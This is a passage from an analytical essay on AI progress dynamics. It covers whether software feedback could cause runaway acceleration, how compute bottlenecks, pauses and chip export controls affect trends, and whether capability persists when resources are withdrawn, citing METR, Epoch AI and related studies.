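Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now, before full automation. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input were both roughly tripling each year. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each point would therefore have to raise research input by about 15 per cent.

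In spring 2026, Anthropic engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. Claude models had gained 16 index points since February 2025, so the speedup is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which makes κ about 0.56. At that value, growth would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its rate without feedback rather than run away. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make κ lower. But the estimate is an average over more than a year, and they expect that the latest points have added more than the earlier ones, which would make the current κ higher.

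### The compute-bottleneck objection

Critics of a software-only explosion point out that AI researchers need to run experiments. If computing power does not grow with the supply of AI labour, the extra AI workers have to wait for chips. Suppose research input is 1/(1/L + 1/C), where L is AI labour and C is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. Multiplying L by ten raises research input by 82 per cent, and even unlimited labour can only double it. If L grows in proportion to technology, κ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when L has grown tenfold.

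Whitfill and Wu analyse the general case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If labour and computing power are poor substitutes, as in this example, a fixed stock of chips limits research input. Explosive growth then requires φ to exceed 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier by enough to sustain acceleration. Whitfill and Wu observe that if φ were that high, human researchers alone could set off an explosion. If labour and computing power are good substitutes, the limit no longer applies and a software-only explosion looks at least possible.

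The evidence on substitution is weak. Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate it from changes in relative prices as inconclusive. But experiments do use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the rest. Tadepalli leaves experimental computing out of his model, so his 49 per cent does not account for this objection.

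A shortage of computing power for training could also limit the feedback, because many improvements help only in large models. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues broke down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and improvements that help at any size contributed only about 2.6. If most new ideas also depend on scale, a laboratory that stopped buying chips might soon gain little from better algorithms.

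The usual reply is that the stock of chips will not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between research fields with an economic loop in which higher output pays for further research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for feedback through better chip designs and about 80 per cent for feedback through chip production. These figures are the researchers' judgements.

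Neither the case for stable growth nor the case for runaway growth requires a fold. A shortage of chips slows growth more as AI labour outruns computing power, which steers growth towards one stable rate. Economic feedback makes runaway growth easier. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* contrasts an economy without automation, which has one stable growth path, with an automated economy whose growth explodes if a dollar spent on running AI returns more than a dollar of output. This model has a threshold, but not two stable growth rates in the same economy.

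### Runaways that end

Several models do include the upper part of the S-shaped curve, where the feedback weakens again. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some parts of model development. If training consists of two equally costly processes and AI keeps improving only one, overall efficiency can accelerate for a while but never more than double. In Burtsev's simulations, research gets harder as technology approaches the limits of the current approach. In one scenario his ratio rises slightly above 1 and then falls back. Progress still reaches his marker for human-level AI after 12.9 years, compared with 24 without feedback, although he chose the parameters for illustration.

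Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the feedback as a series of discrete cycles. A model can improve its successor only after a full cycle, so growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the cycles shrink towards zero length, which he considers highly unlikely. He finds it plausible that progress would move from a human-paced exponential to a much faster machine-paced one and later level off. The two growth rates would occur under different conditions, because laboratories would become far more automated in between, although on a chart the rapid transition would look much like a jump at a fold. Ord does not claim that machine-paced growth would continue if laboratories returned to their earlier level of automation.

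*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026, Epoch AI) adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. If the ability to divide up research improves only slowly, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Such a limit could provide the upper of the two stable growth rates that a fold requires. The lower one would also require feedback that is weak when growth is slow and strengthens as growth picks up, which Trammell's model doesn't include.

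### Thresholds that nobody can locate beforehand

A different argument is that capability itself has critical thresholds. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that the human brain has similar parts to a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, so gradual growth of the same organ produced an enormous difference in ability. Nobody knows which change mattered, the essay argues, so nobody can tell how close current AI is to a similar point. This argument is a reason to expect steep rises in ability, but not necessarily a fold.

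The essay also compares feedback in AI research to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average and grows if it leads to more. By this analogy, the threshold should be easy to detect from below. If each neutron leads to 0.9 new ones, 35 per cent of a burst remains after ten generations, and at 0.99 about 90 per cent does. This slowing of the decay is visible because the length of a neutron generation stays roughly constant, whereas in the growth model without a delay, faster progress hides the slowing.

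Growth rates don't help much either. The table shows three versions of the growth model that all start by growing at 0.2 a year and differ only in κ.

| Feedback, κ | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.90 | settles at 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.48 | keeps accelerating, but never becomes infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.66 | 4.09 | becomes infinite in year 24 |

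After ten years, growth has accelerated in all three, and the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty in current estimates of algorithmic progress. Ord similarly argues, without assuming any particular equation, that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the feedback behaves at capability levels nobody has yet observed.

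In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) simulated AI systems whose benchmark scores became erratic above a critical level of complexity, then trained a detector to recognise the change. They wrote both the critical level and the extra volatility into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that real systems have such a threshold.

The length of a development cycle is easier to measure. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report it, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, because this length limits how fast any feedback can act.

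## Does AI progress return to its trend after an interruption?

If a training run fails or a government cuts off a developer's supply of chips, the next model may come out later or weaker than the trend implied. If the development process has a restoring force, later models should move back toward the trend. To test for this, an analyst needs an interruption, a measure of capability that covers many successive models, and a trend to compare them with.

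### Two ways to score successive models

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first attempt each task, usually in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the geometric mean of their successful times gives the task's length. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

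p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

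*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year at the earlier rate and tenfold at the later one.

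The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, the model's expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The score is 50 per cent when a model's capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, a gain of about 13 index points raises the expected score from 20 to 80 per cent. The same rise takes about 35 points on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α in a single fit and sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index,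 proposes using the index to detect sudden accelerations.

### A six-month delay

The score of each release can then serve as the state. Let e(n) be the number of months by which generation n is ahead of the trend, with a minus sign if it is behind. A simple rule for how deviations persist is

e(n) = ρe(n−1) + shock

where ρ is the share of one generation's deviation that remains in the next, like the slope c in the generation map. At ρ = 0 the next model is back on trend, between 0 and 1 the series returns gradually, and at ρ = 1 the shock is permanent.

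Suppose a model comes out six months behind a trend in which the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and no further shocks follow:

| Generation | Months behind, ρ = 0.5 | Horizon as a share of trend, ρ = 0.5 | Months behind, ρ = 1 | Horizon as a share of trend, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed model | 6 | 31% | 6 | 31% |
| Next | 3 | 56% | 6 | 31% |
| Second after | 1.5 | 75% | 6 | 31% |
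| Third after | 0.75 | 87% | 6 | 31% |

A return to trend requires unusually fast progress for a time. If releases are six months apart, the delay is six months and ρ is 0.5, the developer has to make nine months of normal progress in the first six months after the delay, which is 1.5 times the normal speed. It then needs 1.25 times the normal speed for the next release. If ρ is 1, the developer works at normal speed throughout and stays six months behind.

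Economists often use "hysteresis" to mean that ρ is 1. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers did so in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (1986), where they tried to explain why unemployment in Western Europe rose after the shocks of the 1970s and stayed high. One of their explanations was that people who still have jobs bargain for wages that protect only their own jobs, so employers don't rehire the people they laid off. Blanchard and Summers also used the word loosely for cases where ρ is close to 1.

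Hysteresis in this sense can occur without a fold. When ρ is 1, there are no valleys and no ridge, so the series stays wherever the last shock left it, and an equal shock in the opposite direction brings it back. This is path dependence, as defined earlier. An analyst could distinguish it from a fold by comparing shocks of different sizes, because with a fold small disturbances fade and only one that crosses the ridge lasts, while with ρ at 1 every disturbance has a lasting effect in proportion to its size.

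### Random walks in technology costs

The history of other technologies gives some idea of what ρ to expect. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond analysed records of 66 technologies, including solar panels. In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new level. This is a random walk with drift, the case in which ρ is 1.

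Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from the early part of each record and comparing them with what happened later. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and the forecaster has m years of data, the variance of the error τ years ahead is approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the drift. With yearly shocks of 10 per cent and ten years of data, the typical error ten years ahead is about 45 per cent. If costs instead returned to a known trend with ρ at 0.5, the typical error would level off at about 12 per cent, however long the forecast. The actual errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the random walk implies. The fit improved when Farmer and Lafond let about 0.6 of each shock carry over into the following year's change, so a bad year tends to bring a further loss rather than a recovery.

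Applied to AI, this result would imply that a six-month delay is permanent and that growth continues at the old rate from the new, lower level. But the evidence does not exclude a weak pull back to trend. If ρ were 0.9 a year, a deviation would take between six and seven years to halve, and a record of a few decades could hardly distinguish that from no pull. The cost records also describe whole industries, which, unlike a developer that falls behind, have no rivals to copy.

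### Why the capability record hides dips

Charts of AI progress usually show the best score so far, which cannot fall. Suppose the trend rises by 2 points with each release, all earlier models were on trend, and a new model scores 6 points below it. The record stays at the previous model's score, only 2 points below the trend. If the new model instead scores 6 points above the trend, the record rises to that score and stays there for the next three releases. Its lead over the trend shrinks from 6 points to 4, 2 and then 0, even if the exceptional model had no effect on later ones. An analyst using the record would therefore see small, brief shortfalls and large, lasting gains, even when each model's deviation from the trend disappears by the next release.

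An analyst can avoid this by following all of one developer's releases, including the weak ones, but METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

The measurements are also too noisy to show a delay of a few months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress, more than enough to contain a six-month delay. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, and the doubling time changed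 by less than 10 per cent in every variation. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore much better known than any one model's distance from the trend.

Measurement noise can look like a restoring force. If every real shock is permanent, but each measurement has an independent error with the same variance as the shocks, then on average a third of any measured jump will disappear at the next release. In *yrimon's shortform*, yrimon expected this kind of regression to the mean after GPT-5.2 exceeded METR's earlier trend. Opus 4.6 was one of the next models METR measured. It was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of five hours, so with the 128-day doubling time that yrimon quotes, it should have reached about 7.5 hours. It reached 12, which looks like a move further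 from the trend, but 7.5 is well inside its confidence interval.

Other flaws make deviations look more persistent than they are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A developer making steady progress would move through the easy stretch quickly, and several models in a row would appear above the trend. The index has a similar weakness because its intervals depend on modelling assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both measures may be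 an artefact of measurement.

A change in the growth rate has the same effect if the analyst ignores it. Suppose the scores of 13 models lie exactly on a trend whose growth rate doubles at the seventh model. A single straight line fitted to all 13 leaves the middle models below it and the first and last ones above it. The correlation between neighbouring deviations is about 0.7, which an analyst could mistake for slow recovery. The series for any one developer is also short, so an estimate of ρ would have a wide margin of error even without these problems.

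### Faster growth at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most published analyses of deviations from the AI trend test whether the growth rate has changed, and none gives a reliable estimate of ρ. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

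The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments that is still updated. On the index, the leading models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. That speed-up came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have had the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning later.

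On this account, Anthropic was behind and then caught up. It went on to take the lead, which fits a difference in slopes better than a return to a shared trend. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's slope was somewhat steeper than OpenAI's both before and after the change. A developer with a steeper slope will close any gap and then pull ahead, even without a restoring force. A pull towards a shared trend would weaken as the gap closed, and the two companies would end up level.

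Two of Anthropic's model families provide a stronger candidate for a restoring force. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of a version of the index for Anthropic's models. The Opus models gained about 34.8 points a year, while the larger and more capable Mythos models gained 27 to 29, so the gap was closing by 6 to 8 points a year. dprkay suggests that Anthropic can now train Opus on answers from Mythos, a technique called distillation. Opus has more to learn from those answers when the gap is larger, so distillation would help it catch up, but its progress should slow as it nears the Mythos line. dprkay considers this only a partial explanation, since the latest Opus model is already close to that line, and adds that the error bars are wide enough for the pattern to be noise.

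dprkay also raises the possibility that the index tends to produce straight lines, because researchers design benchmarks in response to what current models can do and developers train models in response to benchmarks. The apparent return to a steady trend would then come partly from the tests.

Some forecasters expected the growth rate itself to return to its old value. After METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not started by then.

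### The claim that a pause leads to rapid catch-up

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that it would achieve little because progress would jump back to its old trend afterwards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument in 2023, writing that developing AI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be less of a "compute overhang". During a pause, chip makers would keep making faster chips and companies would keep buying them. When the pause ended, developers could use all that computing power at once.

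How much progress developers would recover after a pause depends on which inputs keep growing during it. Suppose that 40 per cent of normal progress comes from inputs that keep improving during a pause, such as chips, and 60 per cent from work that stops, such as large training experiments. After a two-year pause, developers could quickly recover 0.8 years of progress, but they would stay 1.2 years behind the old trend. Someone who looked only at the first year after the pause would see very fast progress and might conclude that the pause had no lasting effect. Developers would catch up fully only if every input kept growing at its usual rate, and a ban on new models would give companies less reason to buy chips.

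In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI, searched historical records of technological progress for such catch-up. He looked for a case in which development stalled, the inputs kept improving, and progress then returned rapidly to its old trend, but found no convincing example. The result agrees with the random walk in Farmer and Lafond's cost data, in which a technology has no tendency to return to its previous path.

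Supporters of the catch-up claim can reply that few technologies depend on a single input that improves as quickly and independently as computing power. A war that halts work on faster cars, for example, also diverts the engineers and factories that would have supplied better parts, so no improvements in parts accumulate. The number of suitable cases also matters. If ten interruptions had met the conditions and none had led to catch-up, the true frequency of catch-up could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

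AI progress may have sped up relative to its trend in 2026. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its pretrained models on a fixed set of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower values are better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

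In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes as a null hypothesis that the jump is largely catch-up. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while its research continued and its stock of chips grew. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ideas and unused computing power together. The overhang argument also relies on accumulated ideas and computing power, but here only one company had stalled, and it could learn from the others.

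If, as the hypothesis holds, all the rapid progress since February 2026 is delayed progress, the underlying trend is the average over the whole period, between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. The decline should then slow from 0.156 a year to about that rate once the delayed progress has been made up. If it continues at 0.156, the trend has changed. The fit by Cotra and colleagues has only two straight segments, so it can't show whether progress had slowed in 2024, as gw's account requires.

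The answer also depends on the measure, since a delay could appear in one series but not another. The Epoch index and METR's index, MCI, did not show the break that appears in perplexity. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning, so better prediction need not bring an equal gain on benchmarks. Measures differ even more for horizons in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that an estimate of 26.7 hours for September 2026, reconstructed from the index, is 133 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research work, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes in that data.

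### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, which makes Chinese developers a natural case of disturbed progress. A restriction that stays in force is a repeated push rather than a single shock. If a developer loses k months in every generation and a share ρ of its lag carries over, then

lag(n) = ρ × lag(n−1) + k

and the lag settles at k/(1 − ρ). The values below are illustrative.

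| Months lost per generation, k | Carry-over of the lag, ρ | Settled lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 months |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.7 | 6.7 months |
| 3 | 0.7 | 10 months |
| 3 | 1 | none: grows by 3 months per generation |

A lag that stays roughly constant under lasting controls would therefore suggest that ρ is below 1. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. A lag of a few months after years of controls is some evidence of a pull towards the leaders, but it is weak because the controls changed over time and Chinese companies found ways around them, such as renting advanced chips in overseas data centres.

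Distillation is one way the pull could work, as it may be between Anthropic's model families. A developer that trains on a stronger rival's answers gains more when it is further behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making this kind of training harder, which raises ρ in the equation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 raises k by requiring licences for large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres serving Chinese companies. Either change alone would lengthen the settled lag, and together they would lengthen it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Raising ρ also slows recovery from any later shock, though this equation has no fold.

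Early reports describe delays at two Chinese companies. People familiar with Moonshot AI say it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Its next large model, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027 (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind (Ahmed, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

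A lab that releases models less often can have a larger average lag behind the leaders without falling further behind with each generation. Suppose Moonshot's models are four months behind the leaders on the day they come out, and the leaders advance steadily. With releases every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With releases every 12 months, it grows to 16 and averages ten. If each new model still comes out four months behind, the slower schedule only adds three months to the average lag. But if each model brings only six months' worth of progress and takes 12 months to make, the lag on release day grows by six months every generation. Comparing the lag on successive release days would show which is happening.

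The Business Times published its report a week after the rule took effect, so there is no later release to compare yet. The effects of the chip and distillation restrictions will also be hard to separate, since both tightened at about the same time. Z.AI has responded by releasing GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights. If that is right, a shortage of computing power has pushed Z.AI towards more efficient designs, which would be a restoring force that does not depend on copying the leaders.

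## Does capability fall when the resources behind it are withdrawn?

Export controls mostly limit how fast a developer's computing power grows. Taking away computing power it already has would test for hysteresis more directly. If the development process had two stable states, a developer that became capable at one level of computing power would stay capable until it fell well below that level. It would then need the original level to recover.

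Capability can also outlast the resources behind it without hysteresis. One reason is storage, since a trained model's weights keep working after the computers that trained it are gone. Another is continuing progress, as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute. A third is entrenchment, because users and firms that have built a model into their work find it hard to switch.

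Progress in training efficiency is the easiest of these to mistake for hysteresis. Suppose a task needs 100 units of training compute today and the requirement falls tenfold each year. A developer slowly raises its compute budget and gains the ability after a year, when the budget reaches 10 units. It then cuts the budget, and its new models lose the ability a year later, when the budget drops below 1 unit. A chart of ability against compute would appear to show a hysteresis loop. But if the developer raised the budget again, the ability would return at 1 unit or less, whereas with true hysteresis it would return at 10.

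Changing the budget more slowly also helps to distinguish hysteresis from progress in methods. The gap between gain and loss settles at a fixed width under hysteresis, but widens under progress because the methods have longer to improve.

| | What persists | What would end it | If compute rises and falls a second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A trained model's weights | Deleting every copy | The old model works throughout |
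| Continuing progress | Better methods and data | Forgetting them | New models gain the ability at a lower level than before |
| Entrenchment | Users' habits and firms' systems | An alternative good enough to repay the cost of switching | Use may change late, but ability does not depend on it |
| Hysteresis | Either of two self-maintaining states | Pushing compute past a threshold | Gain and loss happen at the same two levels as before |

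Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a developer that lost most of its chips could still run its old models. If a model needs eight chips to hold its weights, it stops when only seven are available and starts again when the eighth returns. The threshold is the same in both directions, so there is no hysteresis. To rule out stored models as the reason capability persists, and to learn about the development process, an investigator has to measure models trained after the cut.

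### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also has a median of about tenfold, but its individual estimates range from 2 to 400 and it describes the method as quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold for algorithmic efficiency, from a 2024 study. This uncertainty affects how long a developer would take to recover from a cut in compute. After a tenfold cut, a developer whose methods kept improving tenfold a year could match its old models in a year. At 50-fold it would take seven months, and at twofold more than three years.

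The cost of training a model at the level of GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year (Willison, 2026).

The price of using an ability has fallen quickly too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025. They attribute about threefold to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Competition can therefore lower the price of an ability without changing the compute it needs.

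*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in price, about 40 per cent a year per token at constant quality. It covers the whole range of models on sale, while the faster estimates follow the cheapest ones. Its index did not fall from January to July 2026, and the data do not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. The listed prices of existing models fell by only about 7 per cent a year, and nearly all of the overall decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. If developers stopped releasing models, the old ones would keep working, but most of the fall in price would probably stop.

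Better methods shift the curve relating compute to capability, so each level of capability needs less compute. The new curve still has one level of capability for each amount of compute. If methods stay fixed during the test, a developer that reduces its compute and then restores it moves down and back up the same curve.

Some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale. Epoch AI takes an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Cutting a transformer's training compute 30-fold, from the larger amount to the smaller, therefore has the same effect as cutting an LSTM's about 124-fold. Capability would fall more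 steeply than the cut in chips suggests, but restoring the chips would restore it. Losing compute can therefore be very damaging even if there is no second stable state.

### What a distilled model keeps

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, is another way to keep an ability with fewer resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on its answers. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. Model size here means the number of weights a model uses for each token.

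| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps 86 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. On GPQA it keeps 47 per cent of the teacher's score, but only 19 per cent of the teacher's margin over the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

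These ratios also include what the smaller model could already do before distillation. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) avoids this by testing the student before and after training. The student, a model with 0.6 billion weights, learned from one of two teachers with 8 billion weights to summarise articles. It scored 56.4 before distillation. With the reasoning teacher, which scored 88.6, the student reached 75.1 and so closed 58 per cent of the gap. The other teacher scored 68.8 and its student 56.9, which is 83 per cent of the teacher's score but only 0.5 points more than before distillation.

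A student model that matches its teacher's score may still have lost other abilities. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) lists calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to attacks and knowledge of rare cases among those at risk. One method for testing distilled code models revealed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62 per cent that accuracy scores did not show.

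Epoch AI thinks distillation probably cuts the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, and notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects distillation to contribute less over time. He says a teacher model's answers mainly introduce a new kind of behaviour, and developers then need to do long reinforcement learning of their own to match the best open models.

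Distillation would create a hysteresis loop only if, under the same conditions, it kept capable developers capable and left others behind. It tends to narrow the gap instead, because developers that are further behind gain more from it. If the teacher model disappears, a developer can keep using answers it has saved, but that persistence again comes from storage.

### When an ability does disappear

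Capability is lost most clearly when a developer withdraws access to a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. It could do this quickly because it still had the weights. If it had deleted them, it would have needed to train the model again, and small differences in the data or the random seed would have produced a somewhat different model.

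Abilities can also decline from one version of a model to the next. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84 per cent for the March 2023 version to 51 per cent for the June version. It attributes part of the fall to the June version's weaker response to a request to reason step by step, so some of the ability may have remained in the weights. OpenAI had not lost resources between March and June. Such declines are side effects of further training, like the questions that Martin Schröder's retrained adapters began to get wrong, so they are not evidence of what a shortage of compute would do.

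Know-how is more likely to be lost when resources are withdrawn, because it needs upkeep. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. If designing and testing stopped for long enough, the experienced designers would retire without successors, and a later programme would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it. In their summary for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

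One objection is that reinvention may be fairly quick. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design, but they did not have to build it, and much of the tacit skill lies in building. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) also gives skill a smaller role than earlier work did. It treats a weapons programme as a network of materials, competences, meanings and institutions, all of which would have to unravel for the programme to end irreversibly. The loss of tacit knowledge is only one part of that. A state that lost the skill to design bombs but kept its plutonium, its laboratories and its reasons for wanting bombs could train new designers.

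AI development relies partly on craft. Lambert reports that leading open projects have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. But AI know-how seems easier to rebuild than the know-how behind a weapons programme. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Code and saved experiments also preserve far more of the work than a blueprint does.

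Lapsing skill is nevertheless the most plausible route to true hysteresis. Suppose staff stay skilled only by completing large training runs, and only skilled staff can complete them on a tight budget. On that budget, an experienced laboratory would keep succeeding and keep its skill, while a newcomer would keep failing and never acquire it. If the budget were cut far enough, the experienced laboratory's runs would stop too, and once its skill had lapsed, restoring the old budget would not be enough to restart them. Forgetting alone would not produce hysteresis, because if any laboratory could regain the skill by practising for a year on the old budget, there would be only one stable state, with a slow recovery to it.

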